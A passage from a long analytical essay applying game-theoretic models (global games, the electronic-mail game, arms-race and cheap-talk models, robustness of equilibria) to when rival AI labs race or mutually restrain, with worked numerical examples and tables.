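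Removing the region altogether does change the result. If the labs had common knowledge that the true gain was at least 1, neither could have an estimate below 0, so neither would race unconditionally. Racing would then have no starting point from which to spread, and mutual restraint would be an equilibrium at every estimate. Ruling out the worst case for cooperation would therefore help these labs more than a large improvement in their average forecast, but only if it were common knowledge that the worst case was ruled out.

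*Characterising Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Basteck, Daniëls and Heinemann, 2013) shows that, as the errors vanish, the outcome at a given state depends only on the payoffs at that state and the distribution of the errors. The prior and the payoffs at other states do not affect it, as long as the dominance regions exist. A gain of 4 therefore ends in a race because of the payoffs at 4 and the distribution of the errors, not because 4 is close to 0. It also doesn't matter which economic quantity the model treats as unknown, so labs that were unsure how much they would lose by falling behind, instead of how much they would gain by cooperating, would reach the same outcome at the same payoffs.

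Hoffmann and Sabarwal (2018), in *Monotone Global Games*, prove a version of the theorem with just one dominance region, and with two players it need belong to only one of them. So for racing to be selected, it's enough that one lab might, in some remote circumstance, prefer racing whatever its rival did. There need be no circumstance in which a lab would prefer cooperating whatever its rival did. Hoffmann and Sabarwal also apply the method to a contest in which each of two countries wants to be aggressive only if the other gives way. There, slight doubt about how much one country values aggression doesn't lead to mutual disaster, because the other country backs down as soon as its rival's taste for aggression appears slightly greater than its own. The tendency to race therefore comes from the payoffs of the assurance game, with L greater than G, and not from the use of private estimates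 as such.

### More than two labs, more than two speeds

With more labs, the outcome depends on how much harm a single racer can do. Van Damme and Carlsson show that in a stag hunt with n players, a player at the cutoff thinks every possible number of other players above the cutoff is equally likely. With three labs, a lab at the cutoff therefore assigns a one-third chance each to two, one or none of its rivals being above it.

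Suppose that a lab that restrains gains only if every other lab restrains too, and loses 6 otherwise. With n labs, a lab at the cutoff gains with probability 1/n and otherwise loses 6, so it breaks even on average when the gain is 6(n − 1). Two labs race at any gain below 6, three at any gain below 12, and five at any gain below 24. Now suppose that payoffs are proportional, so that a restrained lab gets its gain multiplied by the share of rivals that restrain and loses 6 multiplied by the share that race. At the cutoff, the average share of rivals that restrain is one half, so the cutoff is a gain of 6 for any number of labs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games: Theory and Applications*, find that a proportional game with a very large number of players has the same cutoff as the two-player game.

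So a slowdown that a single defector would ruin needs much larger gains than one that can tolerate a few.

Labs can also choose among many speeds. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended van Damme and Carlsson's result to any number of players and actions, provided that a player wants to do more of something when others do more of it. They also assume that the lowest action is dominant at low enough states and the highest at high enough ones, that higher states make higher actions more attractive, and that payoffs vary continuously. As the errors vanish, only one pattern of behaviour survives the elimination, and in it each player's action rises with its estimate. (The pattern can be ambiguous at a few estimates where the action jumps.)

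Which pattern survives may depend on the form of the errors, such as whether they are evenly spread or bunched in the middle with a few large ones. This never happens with two players and two actions, or with any number of identical players choosing between two actions. Oyama reproduces a table by Basteck and colleagues that lists where it can happen, including games with three players with different payoffs choosing between two actions, and games with two identical players choosing among four. The form of the errors could therefore matter with as few as three labs of unequal strength. The theory predicts that such labs will settle on one pattern, but because nobody knows the form of the errors in AI labs' forecasts, we can't always work out which.

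Adding an option can also change which of the original outcomes is selected. In an example from Basteck and colleagues, lenders can either extend a borrower's loan or withdraw their money, and they end up withdrawing although all would be better off if they didn't. When they can also lend against collateral, they instead extend the loan without any collateral. Fearful lenders can now ask for collateral rather than withdraw, which is enough to stop the fear from spreading. A partial slowdown that protects a lab against a racing rival might have a similar effect, but that depends on payoffs that nobody has measured.

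### Two good forecasts and a race

Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to each of two labs, and a lab that is left behind loses 6. Lab A estimates the gain from mutual restraint at 4.05, and lab B estimates it at 3.96. Both labs know that neither lab's estimate is ever wrong by more than 0.1. Both would rather share abundance than dominate, and each knows that the other thinks cooperation is well worth having. Each would restrain if it were at least 60% confident that the other would too. Yet by the reasoning above, both race, and each gets 0 instead of about 4.

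More accurate estimates wouldn't help the labs, since the limit stays at 6 however small the errors are. Reducing the loss from being left behind would help. If L were 3, racing would spread only to labs with estimates below 3, and both of these labs could restrain. A gain larger than 6 would also work, and publishing the forecasts might too, if it gave the labs one shared estimate in place of two private ones.

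The weakest part of the argument is that it seems to require the labs to work through about eighty steps of reasoning at this level of accuracy. Van Damme and Carlsson admitted that Rousseau credited his hunters with far less, since they gave no thought even to the next day. Morris and Shin answer that players don't have to work through the steps. A player who treats every proportion of cooperating rivals as equally likely, and chooses the best response, will make the same choice as one who has done all the reasoning.

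That answer makes the outcome easier to believe but changes the reason for it. A lab that uses the rule of thumb races at 4 because it knows nothing about its rival and plays safe. Lab A knows a lot about lab B, including that B's estimate is close to its own and that B would like to share. If A has reason to think B will act on that wish, the rule of thumb is bad advice, and only the full chain of reasoning still gives A a reason to race. To trust B, A would also have to overcome a doubt that neither lab has faced so far, which is that its rival may agree with every forecast and still prefer to win.

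## Doubts about what a rival wants, and whether talking removes them

Doubts about whether a rival would rather win than share can feed on each other, as Thomas Schelling described in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. The burglar would rather leave quietly, and the householder would be glad to let him. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar wants to, and either man may fire first.

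Schelling asked in 1958 whether two rational players who understood their predicament could still fall into this trap. In his formal model, the doubt came from false alarms. Either side might attack by mistake, which gave the other more reason to attack first. Talking can't fix a faulty alarm, but it might help if the doubt is about motives, because then each side has information the other wants.

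### Greedy states and peaceful ones

In 1997 the political scientist Andrew Kydd built a model in which a state is either greedy and wants war, or a security seeker and wants peace. Each state knows its own kind but not its rival's. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023) work through a simple version in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*. As before, a peaceful player can restrain if the chance that its rival is greedy is at most 0.4 when G is 4, or 0.6 when G is 9.

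If one lab in a hundred is greedy and will race whatever happens, the other ninety-nine can ignore the risk. Racing doesn't spread to them, because each would race only if it had a large doubt about its rival.

Above the limit, distrust on one side is enough to make both labs race. Suppose everyone knows that lab A is peaceful, but A thinks lab B is more likely than not to be greedy. A races, and B, which may also be peaceful, expects this and races too. So a lab that announces that it values abundance, and is believed, may still face a racing rival, because the rival knows it isn't trusted.

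### Every degree of ambition

Real motives probably come in more than two kinds. In *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004), each side's willingness to race can take any value in a range, and a very small share of players who always race can then make everyone race.

In their model, racing costs a player c, which is its type. The cost can be money, but it can also be a dislike of what racing does to the world, less any pleasure in being first. A player who restrains while the rival races loses d, and one who races alone gains a small advantage, a. Taking d to be 10, the payoffs are:

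| Lab's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 0 | −10 |
| Race | a − c | −c |

In the report's usual terms, G is c − a and L is 10 − c. A lab with a high c loses a lot by racing, so it has much to gain from sharing. A lab whose c is below a would race whatever its rival did. Each lab knows its own c but not its rival's, and the two values are independent, so a lab can't infer anything about its rival's motives from its own.

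Baliga and Sjöström argue that it is reasonable to treat many of a leader's motives as independent of a rival's, such as the prestige of leading a nuclear state or the need to please an important constituency. How much the head of an AI lab enjoys being first is arguably similar. This independence is the main difference from the global game, where a lab's own estimate is a good guide to its rival's.

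If q is the probability that the rival races, a lab does better to race when its c is below

10q + a(1 − q).

A lab races whatever it expects its rival to do if its c is less than a. Because such labs exist, q is positive, so a lab also races if its c is slightly above a. That raises q further, which leads labs with a slightly higher c to race as well. Whether this process stops depends on how c is distributed among labs.

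Baliga and Sjöström's answer is the multiplier condition, which requires that, for every cost c in the range, the share of types with a cost below c is at least c/d. Suppose the condition holds but racing stops spreading at some cost k, with a share q of types below k. A lab with cost k must then be indifferent between racing and not racing, so k equals qd + a(1 − q), which is greater than qd because a is positive. But the condition requires qd to be at least k, so racing can't stop at k or anywhere else. Both sides therefore race with certainty, however small a is.

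### Two illustrations

Two invented cases show how much the distribution matters. To simplify the arithmetic, a is zero in both, and c is slightly below zero for labs that enjoy racing for its own sake. A lab then races when its c is below 10q.

In one case c is equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 8, so about 1.2% of labs always race. In the other the range is −0.1 to 12, so about 0.8% always race.

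| Steps of reasoning | Share racing, c up to 8 | Share racing, c up to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 13% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 48% | 4.2% |
| 14 | 100% | 4.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 4.8% |

Each percentage point added to the chance that a rival races raises the highest cost at which a lab will race by 0.1. When costs run up to 8, a band of 0.1 contains about 1.23% of labs, so each new group of racers brings in a larger one. When costs run up to 12, the band contains only about 0.83%, so each new group is smaller than the last, and racing stops spreading at roughly 5% of labs. The tipping point is a cost range exactly 10 wide, where the band contains 1% of labs.

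The wider range also includes labs that would rather fall behind than race. About a sixth of the labs in the second case are of this type, with a c above 10. Baliga and Sjöström excluded such types in 2004 by assuming that every player would race against a rival certain to race, but included them in a later paper, *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*. In that paper, fear of the players who always race pushes players with a similar c to race, while the presence of players who never race reassures those with a c close to theirs. Each effect spreads to the next types, and if the types are spread thinly enough, the two cascades meet at a single cutoff, as they do here.

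Racing can also fail to spread because the types are too similar. Suppose 1% of labs always race and the rest have a c between 5 and 8. The most easily frightened of the rest would race only if it thought its rival was more than 50% likely to race, and the 1% alone give it no reason to think that. There is therefore an equilibrium in which everyone but the 1% restrains, as well as one in which everyone races. Baliga and Sjöström's result requires rivals to be quite unsure how strongly the other side feels, and not only whether it prefers sharing to winning. There have to be enough labs at every degree of ambition for the fear to pass from each to the next.

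When the fear does spread from lab to lab, it prevents cooperation that would be possible in the global game. Two labs from the first case, each with a c of 7, have a G of 7 and an L of 3. Each needs only a 30% chance that its rival will show restraint to make restraint worthwhile, so restraint is easily risk dominant. If the doubt were about a shared estimate of G, they could cooperate. Here they race, because neither knows that the other's c is as high as its own. Baliga and Sjöström note that risk dominance plays no role in their result.

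They point out that the spread needs distrust on both sides, so it can't start if one player's preferences are common knowledge. Suppose everyone in the first case could see lab B's c. Whenever c was above about 0.12, which is 97% of the time, there would be an equilibrium in which B restrained and A did too, unless A was one of the 1.2% that always race. So a single lab could protect both by proving that it valued abundance, though an announcement would fall well short of proof.

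### Why an announcement might be worthless

Economists call a message cheap talk if it binds nobody and sending it does not directly change the sender's payoff. A lab's announcement that it values abundance is cheap talk, and so is a treaty that no one can enforce.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that talk is especially unlikely to work in a stag hunt. Regardless of its own plans, each player wants the other to restrain. A lab would therefore say it wants to share even if it plans to race, in order to encourage its rival to hold back. A listener who understands this learns nothing from the words and should ignore them. The objection applies to the model above, where a racer is better off by an amount a if its rival restrains.

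The most obvious code, in which ambitious labs say "hawk" and mild ones say "dove", fails. Saying "hawk" alarms the rival, so ambitious labs would rather say "dove". Baliga and Sjöström prove that if all labs whose cost of racing is below some cutoff send one message and all labs above it send the other, both labs still race with certainty.

### How talk can work anyway

They then found a code that does work, in which the toughest and mildest labs say the same thing and those in between say something else. It relies on labs wanting a conversation both to make the rival show restraint and to tell them what the rival will do, so that they can match it. How much they care about each depends on their type.

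A very tough lab will race regardless, so it only wants its rival to hold back, and it says "dove". A normal lab, with a high c, also says "dove", because it dreads an arms race and will risk some exploitation to avoid one. A fairly tough lab mainly wants to match its rival, and it says "hawk". This starts a race with any lab that says "dove", but if both labs say "hawk", both can safely hold back, because each has revealed that it is not among the toughest.

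Their equations can be solved for a particular case. Let c be equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8, d be 10 and a be 0.08, so that 1% of labs always race. Without talk, everyone races. With talk, the labs divide as follows:

| Lab | Cost of racing, c | Share of labs | Message | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 1.12 | 14% | "Dove" | Races |
| Fairly tough | 1.12 to 1.58 | 6% | "Hawk" | Restrains only if the rival also said "hawk" |
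| Normal | Above 1.58 | 80% | "Dove" | Restrains only if the rival also said "dove" |

Both labs restrain about 65% of the time and both race about 13% of the time. In the remaining 22%, a very tough lab races against a normal one that trusted it. If only 0.1% of labs always race, both restrain about 86% of the time and both race about 4% of the time. As labs that always race become rarer, the chance of an arms race falls towards zero, which is Baliga and Sjöström's main result. Every type of lab does better on average with talk than without it.

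In this example, hearing a lab say "dove" slightly raises the estimated chance that it is very tough, from 14% to nearly 15%. The message still leads a normal lab to restrain itself, but only because it rules out labs of middling ambition, which would have said something harsher. Without them, fear can't spread from very tough labs to normal ones, and a normal lab can accept a 15% chance of being exploited. A rival that announces it values abundance is therefore telling the truth about 85% of the time, and a normal lab should respond with restraint.

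I would not rely heavily on this equilibrium to predict how AI labs will behave. It depends on the fairly tough labs, about 6% of the total, choosing to say that they are hawks. In the example they gain at most 0.025 by doing so, while a lab that is left behind loses 10. If they too said "dove", every lab would be saying the same thing and all of them would race.

The game with talk also has other equilibria. In one, the labs ignore each other's messages. Baliga and Sjöström describe another in which the messages carry information, but both labs show restraint only about half the time.

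Talk cannot protect the normal labs completely. In every equilibrium where it prevents some races, labs that always race sometimes do so against a rival that has held back, because they would never reveal themselves in advance. Baliga and Sjöström's historical example is the naval accord of 1935, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British. Britain thought trusting Hitler was a risk worth taking, but he signed the accord with no intention of keeping it.

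A provocation from a lab's own camp may undo the good done by the lab's friendly announcements. In their later paper, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist who knows how ambitious player A is, wants A to race, and can only make public statements. The extremist speaks up only when A would otherwise restrain but is easily frightened. The provocation makes B more likely to race, and A then races out of fear. When the extremist stays silent, B infers that A is not one of the easily frightened types that would have restrained, so B is warier then too. Both players, including the most hawkish types of A, would be better off without the extremist.

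### Why talk fails when the doubt is about a shared payoff

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, reached much more pessimistic results about talk. In their model, both countries can be certain that the other would return cooperation, and certain that the other is certain of this, and still never cooperate. They are unsure how large the advantage of attacking is. This advantage is the same for both, and each observes it with a small error, as in a global game. If the advantage is large enough, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, it is a stag hunt.

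The reason talk doesn't help is easiest to see in their version of the electronic-mail game. Suppose talk did lead some countries to cooperate, and take the one with the lowest signal among them. Its rival must have sent a message that persuaded it. A rival with a signal one step lower would also want to persuade it, and so would send a persuasive message too. But that rival will defect, because its signal is below the lowest one at which anyone cooperates. The persuasive message therefore comes too often from countries that will defect, so the country it was meant to persuade should not cooperate after all. This argument proves Aumann's objection for this game, whatever set of messages the countries can use.

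Their other two results are narrower. They show that when signals can take any value, talk fails if L is greater than G and only one country can speak, with a finite number of messages. If both can speak but each has only two messages, they prove that talk fails when G is less than a seventh of L. L is 6 in this report's examples, so G would have to be below about 0.86, and the proof doesn't cover gains of 4 or 9. Acharya and Ramsay say that they don't know how far the result extends, and they leave open whether richer two-way talk could work.

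The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different sources of doubt. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each side has its own cost of racing, and these costs vary widely. Labs therefore differ in how much they care about matching their rival, and the code sorts them by those differences. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, a country that is just willing to cooperate and one that is just unwilling have almost the same payoffs, so they have no reason to send different messages. Acharya and Ramsay don't attribute the failure of talk to the similarity of the signals alone, since Baliga and the economist Stephen Morris had built an example in which talk works between players with correlated types.

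The results of both models also depend on a racer gaining from its rival's restraint. In an example where it doesn't, Acharya and Ramsay show that a single friendly message is enough to bring about cooperation. They find such a case implausible for countries, and it is hard to see why an AI lab bent on winning would be indifferent to its rival slowing down.

When a lab announces that it values abundance, rivals can learn about its motives. Even if they believe the announcement completely, it doesn't reduce any doubt about whether falling behind is ruinous. Acharya and Ramsay think their model fits the outbreak of the First World War better than that of the Second. Before the First, states were unsure how much military technology favoured attack, whereas the doubt before the Second was about Germany's aims. AI labs probably have both kinds of doubt at once, and neither paper proves anything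 about the combination.

### When rivals meet more than once

All of these players choose once, whereas AI labs choose repeatedly and can watch what their rivals do as well as listen to them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems that arise in this setting. Mistrust is uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. Misperception is an error in observing what the rival has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the rival has perceived, or about how much it now trusts you.

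Letting one lab move first can help even if the labs interact only once. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 1 to each lab, mutual racing 0, racing alone 0.5 and restraining alone −1. If both labs choose at once, they can cooperate only if each puts the chance that the other is greedy at one third or less. If A moves first, and B misreads A's restraint as racing only 1% of the time, A will restrain as long as it puts the chance that B is greedy below about 0.49. A can't gain by racing first, since B would see it and race too.

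Acemoglu and Wolitzky then let the labs take turns moving first, indefinitely. They assume that each lab cares only about the current round, so neither holds back now in order to benefit later. Suppose two peaceful labs each start out thinking there is a 10% chance that the other is greedy, and B misreads A's first move as racing.

If errors are public, A knows when B has misread its action. If B then races, A can excuse this and keep showing restraint until B reads A's action correctly. Peaceful labs are therefore certain to end up cooperating.

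If errors are private, A sees only that B has raced. A knows that B might have been reacting to an error, but errors are rare, so with these numbers A now puts the chance that B is greedy at about 85%. A races, which seems to confirm B's suspicion, and the two peaceful labs then race permanently. Each has a record of the other's aggression, though both have been honest throughout.

If errors are private and each lab remembers only the last round, conflict comes and goes. After enough rounds, a lab realises that a conflict could easily have started by accident and is therefore weak evidence about its rival, so it tries restraint again. With the numbers above, this happens every 12 rounds. If errors are ten times rarer, it happens every 118, because a conflict is then stronger evidence against the rival. Between peaceful labs, the share of rounds with some conflict is about 6% either way. Acemoglu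 and Wolitzky show that when the game repeats, better information needn't make tragic conflicts between peaceful states a small proportion of all conflicts. Kydd had concluded from one-shot models that it should.

These results suggest that a lab that has slowed down and announced that it values abundance gains little by repeating the announcement. It would gain more by finding out how its rival interpreted the slowdown, because an error that both labs know about does no lasting damage.

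Patient labs have another reason to hold back, because racing today may set off a lasting race. Balsgaard's *Arms Races and War* (2016) repeats Baliga and Sjöström's game without end and lets players punish any racing by racing from then on. Suppose the costs of racing are spread evenly from 0 to 1, racing alone brings an advantage of 0.1, and being left behind brings a loss of 0.8. If the game is played once, 33% of players race. If it repeats and each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, his formula gives 3%.

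But his formula also implies that having more pacifists, the players who would never race even against a racer, can increase racing. Lowering the loss from being left behind to 0.6 raises their share from 20% to 40%. In the one-shot game, this reassures everyone, and the share racing falls from 33% to 20%. In the repeated game, the share racing rises from 3% to 5%, because an aggressive player is now more likely to go unpunished. This mechanism requires a later round in which to punish racing, so it would fail if one burst of racing won a permanent lead. Where it does hold, a lab that says it values abundance should avoid implying that it would hold back no matter what its rivals did.

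## The case that large gains protect cooperation from doubt

When L is 6 and G is 4, a lost message or a slight difference in forecasts can make two labs race although both would rather share, but they need not race if G is 9. If advanced AI makes the gains from sharing large enough, small doubts might therefore stop mattering. The engineer Eric Drexler gives a reason to expect very large gains, and the economists Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris worked out how much doubt cooperation can withstand for a given gain.

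### A thousandfold growth in resources

In a 2018 talk in London, Drexler began with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources, so that one can gain only what the other loses. Ordinary growth does little to ease this conflict. If the parties start with equal shares, the stock grows by half and one party takes 90% of it, the other ends up poorer than it began. But if AI automates so much work that the stock grows a thousandfold, the other party's 10% makes it 200 times as rich as it was at the start.

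Drexler then assumes diminishing returns. He treats the value of resources as roughly logarithmic, so each doubling is worth the same. If a party's starting share has a value of 0, any other holding is worth the natural logarithm of how many times larger it is. Half of a thousandfold total is 1,000 times the starting share and is worth ln 1,000, or 6.9. Ninety per cent is 1,800 times the starting share and is worth ln 1,800, or 7.5. So the party that grabs 90% gains only 0.6 more than it would from an equal split.

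Grabbing also invites conflict. If it has a probability r of sending the grabber back to its starting share, it is worth (1 − r) × 7.5, which is less than 6.9 when r is above about 8%. The same calculation for other amounts of growth gives:

| Size of the new total | Value of half | Value of 90% | Value of the remaining 10% | Risk that cancels out the grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 | 59% |
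| 10 times | 2.30 | 2.89 | 0.69 | 20% |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 5.19 | 3.00 | 11% |
| 1,000 times | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 | 8% |

Even taking everything is worth only 7.6, and a 9% risk cancels it out. Drexler concludes that, once risk is counted, trying to take everything has a negative return, and that each party does best to aim for a division the others will think reasonably fair.

The gap between half and 90% is 0.59 in every row. On a logarithmic scale, then, growth leaves the value of the extra share unchanged and gives the grabber more to lose. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler's written version of the argument, notes in a footnote that most people would care far more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling an enormous windfall, so a plain logarithm probably understates his case.

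The same footnote adds that the decision-makers must face effectively a single choice about the whole expansion. If the thousandfold growth instead came as ten doublings, and a party whose grab failed lost only its share of the current doubling, the risk needed to deter a grab would rise from 8% to 46%. This is because half of a doubled total is worth 0.69 and 90% is worth 1.28. The result also depends on diminishing returns. A party that values every unit of resources equally would accept a risk of up to 44% to take 90% of the thousandfold total.

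Drexler acknowledges that people who care about relative status will still compete for it, although he thinks growth makes this easier to bear, since the rich can stay ahead while everyone becomes comfortable. He calls the desire for power over others "problematic" and doesn't claim that abundance removes it.

He adds that AI changes incentives "provided that these prospects and their implications are understood in advance". In the talk he said this would take unofficial discussions between countries, which would prepare draft agreements before officials took the prospect seriously. When events forced officials to do so, everyone would know that everyone else knew that cooperation was the better course. But this is only two layers of knowledge, and players in the electronic-mail game can have 33 layers and still race when G is 4. So the protection from doubt has to come mainly from the size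 of the gains.

Drexler's argument is mainly about G. Suppose a lab that races alone wins 90% of the thousandfold total but runs a 20% risk of ending up back where it started. Racing alone is then worth 0.8 × 7.5, or 6.0, against 6.9 for mutual restraint, so G is 0.9. Without that risk, G would be −0.6, so the risk can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Whether G exceeds L also depends on what happens to a lab that holds back while its rival races.

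### Where the unravelling stops

In the electronic-mail game, racing spreads from lab A's first unanswered message, which A thinks slightly more likely than not to have gone astray. If G is 9, L is 6 and one message in a hundred goes astray, restraint is worth

0.4975 × 9 − 0.5025 × 6 ≈ 1.5

to A, provided that B restrains when the message does arrive. So A restrains, and the induction fails at that step. In general, it fails once (1 − ε)G exceeds L, which here means once G is above about 6.06. The labs know no more about each other than they did when G was 4. They simply need less confidence.

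There is then an equilibrium in which each lab races if it has sent no messages and restrains otherwise. In the good state, both restrain 99% of the time. In the remaining 1%, A's first message is lost and A restrains alone.

Labs that agreed to restrain only after, say, 17 messages wouldn't need to wait that long. A lab with 16 on its screen would think it about as likely as not that its rival had reached 17, and when G is 9, even odds are enough to make restraint worthwhile. It would therefore restrain at 16, its rival would then restrain at 15, and so on down to 1.

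A larger gain also lets labs cooperate over a less reliable channel. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* changes the game by having a mediator inform both players in the same way. The riskier and more rewarding action is then possible as long as the chance of a failed message is below a limit set by the payoffs. To see how such a limit could arise, suppose a mediator writes to both labs only in the good state, and each letter has the same independent chance of being lost. A lab that receives its letter should restrain if the chance that the other letter arrived is above its critical belief. The letters could therefore fail up to 40% of the time when G is 4, and up to 60% when G is 9.

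The global game has almost the same threshold, since racing spreads to higher values of G only until G reaches L. Two labs with estimates near 9 can therefore both choose restraint, whether their errors are large or tiny.

### How much doubt a gain can absorb

These two games contain particular kinds of doubt, and another kind might do more damage. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, looked for equilibria that survive every kind of small doubt. They start from a game with known payoffs and consider all games with the same players and actions in which, with probability 1 − ε, every player knows that its payoffs are the original ones. With probability ε, the payoffs may be anything. An equilibrium of the original game is robust if, when ε is small enough, every one of these games has an equilibrium in which the players behave almost as they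 do in the original equilibrium.

The doubt is small only in that an outsider would consider the original payoffs very likely to be the true ones. The players may hold any beliefs about each other's beliefs.

Kajii and Morris proved that an equilibrium is robust if the players' critical beliefs add up to less than 1. For two identical labs, restraint is therefore robust if each lab's critical belief is below one half, which is the case whenever G is greater than L. To see why, suppose ε is 1% and G is 9, so that the critical belief is 0.4.

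- In the 1% of cases where the payoffs are different, suppose the worst, that a lab races.
- A lab that can't tell whether it is in one of those cases races only if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to race. So 1% of bad cases can frighten labs into racing in at most 0.4/0.6 as many good ones, or 0.67%.
- Those new cases of racing can frighten the other lab in at most another 0.44%, and so on.

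The sum 1% + 0.67% + 0.44% + … is 3%, so however intricate the doubts are, there is an equilibrium in which both labs restrain at least 97% of the time. When G is 4, the critical belief is 0.6, so each step can add 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as many cases as the last, and racing can then spread to every case.

| G, with L at 6 | Critical belief | Most that a 1% doubt can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | Everything |
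| 6.5 | 0.48 | 13% |
| 7 | 0.46 | 7% |
| 9 | 0.40 | 3% |
| 30 | 0.17 | 1.25% |

In general, for two identical labs with critical belief p, a doubt with probability ε can prevent cooperation with probability at most ε(1 − p)/(1 − 2p). Labs whose gain from cooperating is just above the threshold have little protection, because the multiplier on ε is large. A much larger gain brings the multiplier close to 1.

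Kajii and Morris also suggest a rule for players who can't follow long chains of reasoning. If the payoffs really are common knowledge, perhaps because someone announced them publicly, the players should choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone. Otherwise, they should choose an action that remains an equilibrium whatever the fine details, if there is one. Under this rule, players with a gain of 9 show restraint in both cases. With a gain of 4, they show restraint after a public announcement and race without one.

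The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of labs grows. If restraint benefits a lab only when every lab restrains, the critical belief of each of n identical labs must be below 1/n, so G must be more than (n − 1)L, as in the global game.

The theorem assumes that AI labs are nearly certain of the payoffs before they learn anything in private, so it doesn't cover every doubt they might have. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, where the costs of racing range widely, two labs can race with probability 1 even though G is well above L for both. A large gain protects cooperation when there is a small chance that a rival is unusual, but not when labs know little about what rivals are generally like.

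The theorem also requires the labs to share a prior, so that they would agree on the probabilities if they had the same information. An example by Kajii and Morris shows why. The possible situations form a long row, and at one end, the bad end, lab A would race regardless. Each lab can narrow the true situation down to two neighbours, and is 99% sure that it is the one nearer the bad end. Each is therefore almost sure that its rival's pair is one step nearer the bad end than its own. Even if both labs initially thought the bad end extremely unlikely, racing spreads along the whole row if the critical belief is above 0.01. With L at 6, a gain of 500 would not prevent this spread. Two labs would be in this position if their outlooks on AI differed so much that each habitually thought the other more alarmed than itself.

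But small, unrelated doubts do little harm. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium survives small enough doubts if each player's private information reveals nothing about the other's. Restraint would then survive even when G is 4. This is why a 1% chance that a rival is greedy did not, by itself, make peaceful labs race.

### Why large gains don't rule out a race

Robustness guarantees only that an equilibrium with mutual restraint exists. In both the electronic-mail game and the global game with L fixed at 6, universal racing remains an equilibrium no matter how large G is, because a player who shows restraint against a rival sure to race loses 6 whether G is 9 or 9,000.

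Universal racing can disappear if, in some circumstances, restraint would be best even if the rival races. Morris and Shin work through an example of this by Carlsson and van Damme. With the payoffs multiplied by ten, racing yields 0, and restraint yields x if the rival restrains and x − 10 if it races. Here x can represent the danger of racing, which makes restraint more attractive whatever the rival does. G is then x and L is 10 − x, so x = 4 gives the smaller-gain payoffs. Whatever the rival does, racing is best when x is below 0 and restraint is best when x is above 10.

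Suppose each lab estimates x with an error of up to 1, and treats its estimate as correct. A lab with an estimate of 9 sees a 12.5% chance that its rival's estimate is above 10, in which case the rival restrains. Even if the rival races in every other case, restraint is worth

0.125 × 9 − 0.875 × 1 = 0.25,

so this lab restrains. The calculation comes out positive for every estimate down to 8.93. Labs a little below 8.93 can then count on those above it, and restraint spreads downwards just as racing spreads upwards from 0.

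| Step | Labs above this estimate restrain | Labs below this estimate race |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 8.93 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 8.14 | 1.86 |
| 3 | 7.55 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 6.70 | 3.30 |
| 8 | 5.95 | 4.05 |
| No limit | 5 | 5 |

The two processes meet at 5, where G and L are equal. A lab with an estimate of 6 restrains and expects its rival to do the same, so universal racing is no longer an equilibrium. The larger-gain payoffs require a wider gap between the two outcomes, with restraint yielding x − 15 against a racing rival. This moves the meeting point to 7.5, and an estimate of 9 is safely above it.

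Even very unlikely circumstances that favour restraint can have this effect. Oyama (2023), in *Robustness to Incomplete Information*, gives a proof that works like the electronic-mail game in reverse. Each lab is in a situation numbered from 0 upwards. At 0, restraint is best for the lab whatever its rival does. At every other number, G is 9 and L is 6. The two labs' numbers always differ by one, and lower pairs are slightly more likely than higher ones. A lab at 1 therefore thinks there is a more than 50% chance that its rival is at 0 and will restrain. It needs only 40%, so it restrains too. The same reasoning then applies at 2, at 3 and at every higher number, so both labs always restrain, even though the chance that either is at 0 can be arbitrarily small.

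How easily a belief can spread in this way depends on how players' information overlaps. Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, measure this by the information's "belief potential". They show that an equilibrium is the only possible outcome if its critical belief is below the belief potential. Kajii and Morris add that the belief potential is less than one half when the number of situations is finite. A lower critical belief for restraint therefore makes it harder for racing to spread and lets restraint spread through more kinds of information.

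The process can start only if, in some circumstance, a lab would think racing so dangerous that it should hold back even while its rival races. In the idealised race experiment with payoffs of 59 and 121.6, that requires a probability of disaster above 0.921. If the labs had common knowledge that the danger could never be that high, the process could not start, and a race would remain possible however large the gain.

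### What the loser keeps

So far, G has risen while L has stayed at 6. But a larger prize is also worse to lose. Drexler's thousandfold growth can illustrate how much this matters.

Suppose there is a 20% risk of disaster if one lab races and a 50% risk if both do. A disaster returns both labs to their starting shares. Otherwise, a lab that races alone ends up with 90% of the new total, and two labs that both race share it equally. Let the last 10% go to others, so that a lab that restrains while its rival races keeps only what it had at the start. The payoffs are:

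| Lab's own choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 6.91 | 0 |
| Race | 0.8 × 7.50 = 6.00 | 0.5 × 6.91 = 3.45 |

G is 0.91 and L is 3.45, so the critical belief is 3.45/(3.45 + 0.91), or about 0.79. Even though everyone could be a thousand times richer, each lab needs to be about 79% sure that its rival will restrain before it does the same.

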